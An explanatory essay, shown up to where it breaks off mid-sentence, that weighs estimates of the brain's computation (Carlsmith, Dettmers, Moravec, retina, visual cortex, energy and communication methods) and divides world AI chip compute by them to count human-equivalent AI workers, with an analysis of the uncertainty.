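Glia are brain cells other than neurons. Some take part in processing information, though researchers once thought they were mainly support cells. In zebrafish, glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are not working and then help change its behaviour. The whole brain has about one glial cell for each neuron, so if modelling a glial cell takes as much compute as modelling a neuron, including glia would at most roughly double the compute needed to model neurons' firing. Glia may well need less, since by one estimate a glial cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

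Neurons also release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which spread slowly to whole groups of cells. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. The electric fields around active neurons can also affect their neighbours, but they typically change a neighbour's voltage by less than half a millivolt, and a resting neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire.

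The argument is weaker for gap junctions, channels that let current flow directly between neurons. They can pass signals continuously, so a simulation may have to update them every millisecond, about 1,000 times as often as a spike reaches an ordinary synapse. Carlsmith's best guess that they add little rests mainly on his impression that experts consider them a minor part of the brain's processing. If there were one gap junction for every 100 synapses and each update took one FLOP, simulating them would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within his range but well above the bottom of it.

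### What dendrites compute

The count so far treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. But when several inputs arrive together on the same branch of a dendrite, they can set off a spike within that branch, with a larger effect than the same inputs would have separately. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendritic spikes were five to ten times as frequent as spikes from the cell body.

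Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, argued that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computation they add. Each branch combines only the inputs that reach it, so there can't be more combining steps than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOP to add them up and perhaps 10 to turn the sum into an output, or 1,010 in total. If the inputs are on 10 branches, each with its own 10-FLOP step, the total rises to 1,120. Even a separate branch for every input would add only about 11 times the original 1,010 FLOP.

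That example assumes the computer processes every input at every time step, while the synapse count includes only the spikes that arrive. If branches need an update every millisecond, they can easily become the largest part of the total. At 11 FLOP per update, 100 branches per neuron would bring the whole brain to 1.1×10^17 FLOP/s, just above Carlsmith's range. With as many branches as synapses, the total would reach 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Several experts told Carlsmith that a few branches per neuron would probably be enough. Baccus recalled an estimate of about five, which would take 5.5×10^15 FLOP/s.

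Work by Beniaguev and colleagues points to a much higher figure. They trained a deep neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron, a type of cell in the cortex. Given random inputs, the network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the model's voltage and spikes accurately, millisecond by millisecond. When they removed NMDA receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. These receptors respond most strongly when other inputs have already raised the voltage nearby, so the effect of one input depends on its neighbours.

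The first layer of the large network combines 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications for each millisecond. The other six layers add 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so imitating one neuron takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, and imitating 10^11 neurons would take 2×10^21 FLOP/s. At that rate, all the AI chips of spring 2026 would match only ten brains.

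Carlsmith worked from a 2020 preprint. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) reports five hidden layers. The difference would have little effect on the amount of computation if the layers were equally wide, because most of the arithmetic is in the first layer.

Beniaguev and colleagues showed that a network of this size is sufficient, but they thought a much smaller one might work. Their network also had to predict individual spikes and voltages very precisely, which may be more than the brain's tasks require. Carlsmith adds that a system can be hard to predict without being able to do anything useful. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of a supercomputer, even though forecasters might need one to predict its path.

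Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a high FLOP/s figure. Paul Christiano, another adviser on the project, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* cites a more modest result from Aizenbud and colleagues, who showed that one neuron can compute XOR, responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. A single standard artificial neuron can't do this, but three together can. The result supports the view that dendrites compute, but XOR requires far less than 10^10 FLOP/s.

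In *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, Dehghani (2026) shows how a simple model can predict a complicated neuron well. The paper discusses a recent analysis that predicted a neuron's activity from the simultaneous activity of relatively few others. Simple, direct relationships accounted for more than 90% of the uncertainty about the neuron's output in mice and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*.

To show why this does not prove that neurons are simple, Dehghani constructs an imaginary neuron with two branches of three inputs each. A branch has an effect only when all three of its inputs are active. The neuron fires 6% of the time when neither branch is fully active, 46% when one is, and 86% when both are. A model that adds up the separate effects of the six inputs captures 55% of the available information about whether the neuron will fire. The share rises to 81% if the model is given only a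 summary of each branch, and to 99% if it is given only a single summary of the whole cell. The share rises even though the neuron is unchanged, because the summaries contain less information overall and what they lose includes most of the interactions that the simple model misses.

Carlsmith's method would not need to include those interactions if a simple model could reproduce a neuron's signals. The mouse result doesn't establish that a simple model can do this, because neurons that share inputs can predict each other's activity even if neither causes it. A replacement for a neuron would have to produce the right output from the neuron's own inputs. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in the compute needed to model firing, but he doubts that they raise it far above his range.

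### Dettmers's estimate of 10^21

Tim Dettmers (2015), in *brain vs deep learning singularity*, estimated that the brain performs at least 1.075×10^21 FLOP/s. He used the figure to argue that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. Dettmers compared a neuron to a convolutional network, a type of neural network often used for images, because dendrites combine signals across both space and time. In *comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, Steven Byrnes (2021) sets out the multiplication:

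8.6×10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) = 1.075×10^21

The first two numbers in the formula are the brain's neurons and the updates per second. Each neuron has 10,000 synapses and 250 dendritic branches (5 × 50). The other two fives are the numbers of recent time steps included for the synapses and for the branches. The formula pairs every synapse with every branch, and every recent synapse step with every recent branch step, which comes to 6,250 FLOP per synapse for each update (250 × 5 × 5).

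Dettmers's number of synapses, 8.6×10^14, is close to the top of Carlsmith's range. But Dettmers's update rate is 200 times Carlsmith's highest firing rate, and his FLOP per synapse is about 60 times Carlsmith's highest value. These two differences account for the factor of about 10,000 between Dettmers's result and 10^17.

Byrnes objects that most synapses are not on the branch they are paired with. A computer could process the synapses on each branch and pass on a summary, so the work would depend on the number of synapses plus the number of branches rather than their product. For 10,000 synapses and 250 branches, the sum is about 240 times smaller. The computer could also keep a running record of the neuron's state, which would remove most of the factor of 25 for combinations of time steps. At any given moment, most synapses have been inactive for hundreds of milliseconds, so skipping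 them would save roughly another factor of ten.

Byrnes concluded that Dettmers's figure was about 50,000 times too high. Dividing it by 50,000 gives 2×10^16. Byrnes asks readers not to treat this as his own estimate and defers to Carlsmith's report. He added in December 2025 that he was more confident than ever in this part of his argument.

Dettmers considered his figure a lower bound because it left out glia, gene regulation, protein signalling and other processes. Each may matter to the brain without requiring much computation to imitate. His formula also uses 10,000 synapses for every neuron, although he says about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells, tiny cells in the cerebellum with around 15 inputs each. Leaving them out would cut the total by more than half. The same correction applies to any estimate that multiplies Beniaguev and colleagues' figure for a large cortical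 neuron by 10^11.

### Why the brain might need less

Carlsmith found the arguments for figures below his range more persuasive than those for figures above it. One argument for a lower figure is that neurons are noisy, so the brain may use many of them to represent what a computer could store as a single number. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* notes that researchers can usefully model neurons as simple on–off units because groups of neurons suppress each other's errors.

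If a few variables could replace thousands of neurons, the FLOP/s required might fall by several orders of magnitude. However, the animals in such experiments usually perform very simple tasks, and harder tasks might involve more variables. A computer would also have to calculate how the variables change, which could be difficult even with only ten.

Carlsmith also applied his method to a computer chip, the Nvidia V100. It has about 2×10^10 transistors, which switch up to about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2×10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip can do only about 10^14. Someone who did not understand the chip would overestimate its computing power by a factor of 200,000. Similarly, synapses may be the wrong parts to count in the brain. The comparison can't show how large the error is, though, since a synapse might do more than a transistor.

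Coefficient Giving's summary of the report adds that evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch and had to work with slow, unreliable parts and limited energy, so engineers might find more efficient ways to do the same tasks.

Some tasks may not need the whole brain. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet a few people are born without one, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence. Leaving the cerebellum out might save much less than 80% of the computation, because it has about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. People without a cerebellum often have trouble controlling their movements, so an AI surgeon might need an equivalent even if an AI accountant didn't.

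Small circuits also provide some evidence that simple models can be enough. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that control its muscles. Models that ignore the neurons' branches reproduce these rhythms well, and very different settings for the synapses and cells give similar results. But researchers may have succeeded with such circuits because the circuits are unusually simple. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle, so we can infer little from this failure about how many FLOP/s a good model would need.

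### Simulating a brain and matching its performance

The figures up to 10^25 in older surveys are mostly estimates of the compute needed to simulate the brain's biology, rather than counts of the brain's own operations. Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation estimates rise with the amount of biological detail, from 10^15 for a model of groups of neurons to 10^27 for the states of the brain's protein complexes and 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Such estimates have no natural upper limit, since a simulation can always include more detail.

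Copying a brain into software may require reproducing processes that have little effect on the brain's work, either because they matter for preserving a particular person or because nobody knows which ones are safe to leave out. An informal poll at a 2007 workshop on the subject suggested that a copy would need detail somewhere between individual spikes, which would take 10^18 FLOP/s to simulate, and the cell's metabolism, which would take 10^25. The participants were interested in copying brains, so they were not a representative sample of neuroscientists.

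Simulating a system can take far more computation than matching its results, even for a simple machine. Programmers simulated every transistor of the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that ran at about a million cycles a second. On a computer running at roughly a billion cycles a second, the simulation completed only a thousand 6502 cycles a second, so each one took about a million cycles of the newer machine. A program could produce the 6502's answers by doing the same calculations directly, without simulating the transistors.

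Emulation estimates can still be useful for the worker count if copying a brain is the only way to match its abilities. Grace's median of 10^18 covered both emulation estimates and ones like Carlsmith's, so it depended on how many of each the survey included.

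## Estimating brain computation from function, energy and communication

An estimate based on counting neurons and synapses can be badly wrong if those are the wrong parts to count. Carlsmith therefore looked at three other methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain. The energy method uses physics to set a maximum on the brain's FLOP/s, and the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information.

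### The retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye that detects light and does the first processing of the image. About a million of its neurons, called ganglion cells, send the results to the rest of the brain through the optic nerve. Neuroscientists understand the retina unusually well, and engineers have written robot-vision programs that do similar work.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, used these programs to reach his figure of 10^14 operations a second. He treated each fibre of the optic nerve as reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and took the retina to process about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so the retina's work was worth

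10^6 patches × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec put the volume of the brain at about 100,000 times that of the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain, or 1,000 for each neuron. He accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons together without modelling each one.

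In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg disputed the multiplier of 100,000. He argued that the volumes of the brain and retina aren't comparable because the tissues have different structures. He preferred to count neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but he seems to have got the direction wrong, because a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13.

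Moravec replied in the same exchange that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, with the same materials and energy, so he expected it to maximize computation per unit of volume, not per neuron. He also accepted that the retina might be atypical. It has to be thin and transparent, and vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue, which would make 10^14 too high. But evolution may also have found better designs in the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent, and in that case the estimate is too low.

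Even the retina's volume is uncertain. Carlsmith found estimates of its weight of 0.02 grams and 0.4 grams. With the heavier estimate, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4×10^12.

A bigger problem is that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It adjusts to different levels of light, anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. More recent models are designed to predict the spikes that ganglion cells send, and Carlsmith calculated how much compute two of them require.

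Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network to predict the output of salamander retinal ganglion cells. Predicting one cell's output for one second takes about 2×10^10 FLOP. Most of this computation is in layers that all the cells share, so predicting 2,500 cells takes hardly any more, or about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a retina with a million ganglion cells would need 10^13 FLOP/s. If the cells couldn't share layers, the retina alone would need 2×10^16 FLOP/s.

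Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate retinal cells with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. The network uses about 10^5 FLOP per 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how many cells one network could model, so he assumed one network per cell, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina.

The table scales both kinds of estimate up to the whole brain.

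| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the two networks' 10^13 to 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4×10^3 to 10^5 | 4×10^12 to 10^14 | 4×10^16 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4×10^3 | 4×10^12 | 4×10^16 to 4×10^17 |

The two sets of results don't overlap, although both start from the retina. Whether the computer has to detect edges and movements or reproduce the exact spikes affects the estimate at least as much as the choice of multiplier.

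Carlsmith suspects that the networks use far more computation than the retina's job requires. The salamander network takes in an image of 50 by 50 pixels. For about the same FLOP/s, an image-recognition network can identify the objects in ten colour images of 224 by 224 pixels every second, which probably requires detecting edges too. But neither retina model is complete. Both were tested on a narrow range of black-and-white images, and neither adapts to changes in light. Carlsmith treats the two models as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s.

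### The visual cortex

The visual cortex is the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Carlsmith compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network ranks the correct label among its top five about 95% of the time, roughly as often as a person did on the same test. It uses 10^9 FLOP per image, so it needs 10^10 FLOP/s to process ten images a second, which is about as fast as people can recognise them.

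Getting from there to the whole brain takes two more numbers:

brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × gap ÷ share

The gap is how many times more computation the network would need to recognise images as well as a person does. The share is the fraction of the brain's capacity used to recognise images. Carlsmith estimated that the visual cortex contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and that its first stage, V1, contains 0.3% to 3%. He then had to guess how much of each region is used to recognise images.

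| Case | Part that recognises images | Share of the brain | Gap | Brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3×10^16 to 3×10^17 |

Both guesses change between the low case and the high case. The change in the gap raises the answer by a factor of 100, and the change in the share raises it by a further factor of about 30.

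Networks' smaller input explains some of the gap. A typical network receives about 150,000 input values, while each eye sends signals through a million ganglion cells, which might justify a factor of 10. Networks also did worse than people on unfamiliar kinds of photographs. On ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects in more varied settings, object detectors' accuracy fell by 40% to 45%. A network that did better on such photographs used about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2, but it still made more mistakes than Carlsmith would expect of a person. He added another factor of 10 for the remaining improvement and said that he had pulled the resulting 1,000 out of thin air.

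The share is harder to estimate because the visual cortex does many things at once. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to images also respond to the animal's own movements. Recordings from monkeys give a rough lower limit. In about half of the V1 neurons in one study, the image accounted for on average 28% of the variation in firing. Networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that 28%. Multiplying the three fractions gives 7%, so 1% of V1 looks like a cautious choice.

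Carlsmith still doubts that the question has a proper answer. He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. A wheelbarrow does something horses also do, but no percentage describes the overlap, and choosing a very small one to be safe doesn't help.

The estimate also depends on the choice of network. EfficientDet-D7 also marks where each object is in the picture, which is closer to what people do when they see. It uses 3×10^11 FLOP per image, 300 times as much as EfficientNet-B2. Using it instead, with no other changes, would raise the middle case to between 3×10^17 and 3×10^18 FLOP/s.

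Other tasks have produced lower figures. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, used a speech-recognition system that needs about 10^9 FLOP/s. He assumed that the same job takes more than 0.1% of the brain, which implies less than 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also compared a translation system running at 10^11 FLOP/s with 1% of the brain, which implies 10^13 FLOP/s. AI Impacts quotes his conclusion that computers with 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. These estimates have the same weakness, since nobody has measured what share of the brain understands speech or translates sentences.

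Carlsmith treats his visual cortex estimate as weak evidence that the range from counting neurons and synapses, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, isn't much too low. To get well above 10^17, he would have to assume that matching even 1% of V1 takes about 1,000 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2.

### The energy ceiling

A computer erases a bit when it resets a stored 0 or 1 and keeps no record of which it was. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for this. Erasing a bit reduces the number of states the computer could be in, which lowers its entropy. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the computer has to release some heat into its surroundings. The least it can release is

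k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 bits per second

This maximum assumes that the brain uses all its energy to erase bits and wastes none. But perhaps 40% goes to upkeep such as making proteins, and some estimates put the brain's power nearer 10 watts. Allowing for both would lower the maximum by a factor of about three.

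Converting bits into FLOP also requires assuming how many bits each FLOP erases. An 8-bit addition or multiplication turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits unless the computer keeps a copy of an input. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. In one comparison of digital multipliers, the most efficient design erased 8 × n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits when n is 8.

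| Bits erased per FLOP | Assumption | Most FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every FLOP erases at least one bit | 7×10^21 |
| 8 | 8-bit numbers, with no intermediate results erased | 9×10^20 |
| 512 | 8-bit multiplications on an efficient digital multiplier | 10^19 |

These figures are ceilings calculated only from the brain's power and temperature, so a 20-watt heating pad at body temperature would have the same ones. A ceiling can be a very poor estimate of what a device does. Nvidia's V100 chip uses 300 watts, enough to erase about 10^23 bits a second at room temperature. At one bit per FLOP, its ceiling is 10^23 FLOP/s, about a billion times the 10^14 or so that it actually performs.

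The same mistake would invalidate the count of AI workers. Dividing the worked example's 2×10^22 FLOP/s by 7×10^21 FLOP/s per brain gives about three brains for all the world's AI chips. If 7×10^21 is the most a brain could need, three is the minimum number of brains the chips could match. A true number of 20 million or two billion would also be consistent with that ceiling.

Physics doesn't guarantee that 7×10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing bits, and some difficult calculations don't need to erase any. Suppose a computer has to find the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. Multiplying them recovers the original number, so the principle sets no minimum energy for finding them, yet a computer may need a huge number of FLOP to do it. In theory, a computer can do any calculation almost without erasing bits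 if it keeps enough information to run each step backwards. A brain that worked this way could do things that would take more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s to match.

To rule this out, Carlsmith needs two further claims. The first is that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit, or gives off at least as much heat as erasing one would. The second is that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what that operation does. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel told him they expected something like this to be true. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought some of the brain's processes might come close to doing the same.

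Measurements of the brain's energy use support Kaplan and Riedel. One spike in the cortex gives off at least ten billion times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. Using up one molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 36 times that minimum. The brain uses at most about 2×10^20 ATP molecules a second. Paul Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would put the ceiling on its computation below 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument more convincing than the one from Landauer's principle, and it doesn't really depend on that principle.

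The ceiling is most useful for challenging very high estimates, such as Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^25 FLOP/s for simulating the brain's metabolism, which is more than 1,000 times higher. If Carlsmith's two claims are right, a computer can match the brain's performance without such a detailed simulation. The ceiling does little to narrow the range of estimates below 10^19 FLOP/s.

### Communication

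Slow data movement limits how much work AI chips can do, and it may limit the brain too. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* argues that the brain's communication is also easier to estimate than its computation. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages, and researchers can estimate how much information a spike contains, but they don't know what should count as one of the brain's operations.

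TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. It is the score in a test for supercomputers called Graph 500, in which the machine builds a large random network of points and links. The machine starts at one point and searches outwards along the links, and its score is the number of links it follows each second. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points and synapses as the links, so that a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link:

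(1.8 to 3.2)×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS

In November 2014, Sequoia, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had the highest score, 2.3×10^13. That was just above the bottom of the brain's range and about a thirtieth of the top. AI Impacts calculated that enough computing power to match the brain would cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour.

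To convert the brain's TEPS score into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures on eight supercomputers, which had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would do the equivalent of roughly 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

The brain might not have the same ratio of communication to computation as computers. Carlsmith, who did not check the estimate in detail, points out that this ratio has changed over time in computers. The best ratio also depends on the task, and evolution worked under different constraints than engineers do. In addition, supercomputer speeds usually refer to 64-bit arithmetic, whereas the worked example counts 16-bit operations.

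AI Impacts cautions that the brain's score leaves out communication inside neurons, and that a spike may carry more information than a step in the test. A neuron also has 3,600 to 6,400 links if both incoming and outgoing synapses count, while a point in the test's network has about 32 on average. AI Impacts expected this difference to have only a small effect, because the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of links.

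Christiano suggested comparing how much data the brain and a V100 GPU move, which gives a much lower estimate. Assuming that a spike carries about 10 bits, he estimated that the brain sends 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 bytes a second over long distances. A V100 can move 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3×10^11 to and from other chips. The chip can therefore move 10 times as much data as the brain over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If this suggests that the chip can also compute at least as much as the brain, then matching the brain takes no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s.

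Comparing memory instead reverses the result. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. Matching that would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The V100 is better than the brain at communication but has far less memory, so the estimate depends mainly on which of the two the analyst compares.

Moravec used memory to check his retina-based estimate. He thought a well-balanced computer had about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions a second. At one byte each, the brain's 10^14 synapses made 10^8 megabytes, which exactly matched his estimate of 10^8 million instructions a second. But the check relied on how people built computers in the 1990s. About 1,250 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, would hold 10^14 bytes and do more than 10^18 FLOP/s, so the same reasoning with a modern chip gives a figure about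 10,000 times higher.

### Carlsmith's overall judgement

After weighing all four methods in 2020, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These were personal judgements about unsettled science.

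His appendix gives more detailed probabilities for the fewest FLOP/s that could run a narrower class of models that match the brain's performance. These models have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as in the brain.

| FLOP/s needed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Under 10^13 | About 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | About 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | About 30% |
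| 10^17 to 10^21 | About 20% |
| Over 10^21 | About 5% |

By these figures, there is a 45% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for such a model. This is compatible with his view that 10^15 is probably enough in general, because other software could do the same tasks without copying the brain's layout. The minimum FLOP/s across all possible software can't be higher than the minimum for this kind of model, and may be much lower.

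The range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s has only 60% of the probability. Using it as the full range for B leaves out a 25% chance that a brain-like model needs more and a 15% chance that it needs less. The figures above 10^17 mostly reflect the possibility that synapses need updating at every moment, or that learning and dendrites involve more computation than simple models include.

### Do the methods confirm each other?

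Several methods give results near 10^15 FLOP/s. Their agreement is good evidence for that figure only if the methods could have gone wrong in different ways.

The supercomputer comparison is barely independent of the count of neurons and synapses. AI Impacts also multiplied the number of synapses by the firing rate, so a mistake in either input would affect both results. The only new input is the ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, based on eight supercomputers. In effect, this ratio replaces Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse.

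Moravec's retina estimate is more plausibly independent of the others because it uses neither a firing rate nor a model of a neuron, so it could easily have given a very different result. But it ranges from 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s depending on the multiplier, and the retina models that predict spikes give 10^16 or more. The visual cortex estimate also uses different evidence, but its inputs are so uncertain that an analyst who already believed in 10^15 could reach that figure with reasonable-looking choices. The energy ceiling of 7×10^21 FLOP/s is too high to favor 10^12 over 10^20 or the reverse.

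The methods also share a source of error because Carlsmith relied on conversations with experts for all of them. He had the impression that experts tended to favour either simple or complex explanations in general. An expert who thinks that simple models of synapses are good enough will probably think the same about dendrites and learning. Carlsmith also warned that these experts were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favoured those who expect the brain to need fewer FLOP/s.

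## Doing the division and tracing its uncertainty

The worked example's chips match 20 million brains if one brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s. That brain figure is the middle of a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and each tenfold increase in it cuts the count by a factor of ten. The count is therefore 2 billion brain-equivalents at the low end and 200,000 at the high end.

### The results

The table shows 2×10^22 FLOP/s divided by each brain figure, first at the chips' peak and then at 10% utilisation. The worker columns show these results multiplied by 4.2, which converts nonstop running into 40-hour weeks.

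| Brain FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents at peak | Human-equivalent workers at peak | Brain-equivalents at 10% | Human-equivalent workers at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 8.4 billion | 200 million | 840 million |
| 10^14 | 200 million | 840 million | 20 million | 84 million |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 84 million | 2 million | 8.4 million |
| 10^16 | 2 million | 8.4 million | 200,000 | 840,000 |
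| 10^17 | 200,000 | 840,000 | 20,000 | 84,000 |

The 10% columns are more realistic because Carlsmith's brain figures don't allow for low utilisation. He assumed that a computer would have enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

The division gives more AI workers than there are people alive if chips run at peak throughput and a brain is assumed to perform 10^13 FLOP/s, but only about as many as one large company employs if chips run at 10% utilisation and a brain is assumed to perform 10^17 FLOP/s.

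### Why the brain figure dominates

The formula N = C × s × u / B multiplies and divides its factors, so their logarithms add and subtract:

log N = log C + log s + log u − log B

The worked example assumes 10% utilisation and 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, so the sum is 22.3 + 0 − 1 − 15 = 6.3, and 10^6.3 is about 2 million.

Working in logarithms makes the uncertainties easy to compare. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely a quantity's possible values are spread. When independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances add, so uncertainty about B, whose logarithm is subtracted, adds to the total like any other.

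To use this rule, we need a probability distribution for each factor. We assume that each factor's logarithm follows a bell curve and that its true value has a 90% chance of being in the range given below. Nobody derived 10^13 to 10^17 as a 90% interval, but we treat it as one for this calculation. A 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so the variance of each logarithm is proportional to the square of its interval's width.

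| Factor | Assumed 90% interval | Width in orders of magnitude | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain FLOP/s (B) | 10^13 to 10^17 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 96% |
| Utilisation (u) | 5% to 30% | 0.78 | 0.61 | 3.6% |
| Installed compute (C) | A factor of 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.5% |
| Number of brain-equivalents (N) | | 4.09 | 16.70 | 100% |

The geometric midpoint of the utilisation range is about 12%, which gives a median of 2.4 million brain-equivalents. The 90% interval runs from about 22,000 to 270 million. Knowing B exactly would narrow that interval to a factor of about seven, while knowing only C and u exactly would still leave a factor of 10,000.

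The result is so lopsided because variance depends on the square of each interval's width. The interval for the brain figure, B, is about five times as wide as utilisation's, so it contributes 26 times as much variance. Halving B's interval to two orders of magnitude would still leave B with 85% of the variance. The interval would have to narrow to about a sevenfold range before the other two factors together contributed as much variance as B.

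The result also holds if the other factors are more uncertain than this. B's share falls to 94% if each uncertainty listed earlier for the compute total, including number formats, chips awaiting installation and the share used for inference, is treated as an independent 90% interval. It falls to 89% if another factor of ten is added for differences in how much agent work chips do per unit of peak FLOP/s.

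Independence is a reasonable assumption for most of these factors, since the number of chips Nvidia sold has no bearing on how synapses work. Utilisation may be an exception. Carlsmith assumed hardware that could skip a synapse whenever no spike arrived, which today's chips do poorly. If a high brain figure went with software that today's chips run inefficiently, both would lower the count, and its range would widen. Even if the brain figure and utilisation were perfectly correlated, the range would grow only from about 4.1 orders of magnitude to 4.8.

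### How many years of growth the range is worth

Another way to judge the size of the uncertainty is to ask how long chip companies would take to make up the difference. The time for compute to grow by a factor of 10,000 is

log(10,000) / log(yearly growth)

This is about 8 years at a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, which Emberson found for 2022 onwards, and 10 years at the 2.5 times a year that Epoch AI has found since 2024. Both rates describe the compute that companies add, and total compute follows with a delay.

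Suppose one analyst believes that a brain takes 10^13 FLOP/s and another believes 10^17. The first thinks that the world's AI chips already matched 2 billion brains at peak performance in spring 2026. The second expects them to reach that number between late 2033 and spring 2036 if growth continues. Each factor of ten in the brain estimate shifts the date by only 2 to 2.5 years.

Growth may well slow before then. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output, according to Josh You. He thinks that once frontier developers use most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending stayed flat and this improvement were the only source of growth, compute would take about 35 years to grow by four orders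 of magnitude, and the choice of brain figure would matter for much longer.

### The average count is far above the median

Suppose that B is equally likely to be 10^13 or 10^17. At peak, the chips of spring 2026 would match either 2 billion brains or 200,000, which average to about 1 billion. Averaging the two values of B first gives 5×10^16, and dividing by that gives 400,000 brains. The two results differ by a factor of 2,500 because the high value of B accounts for nearly all of the average of B, while the low value accounts for nearly all of the average of N.

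The same thing happens with the bell curves. If the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, then

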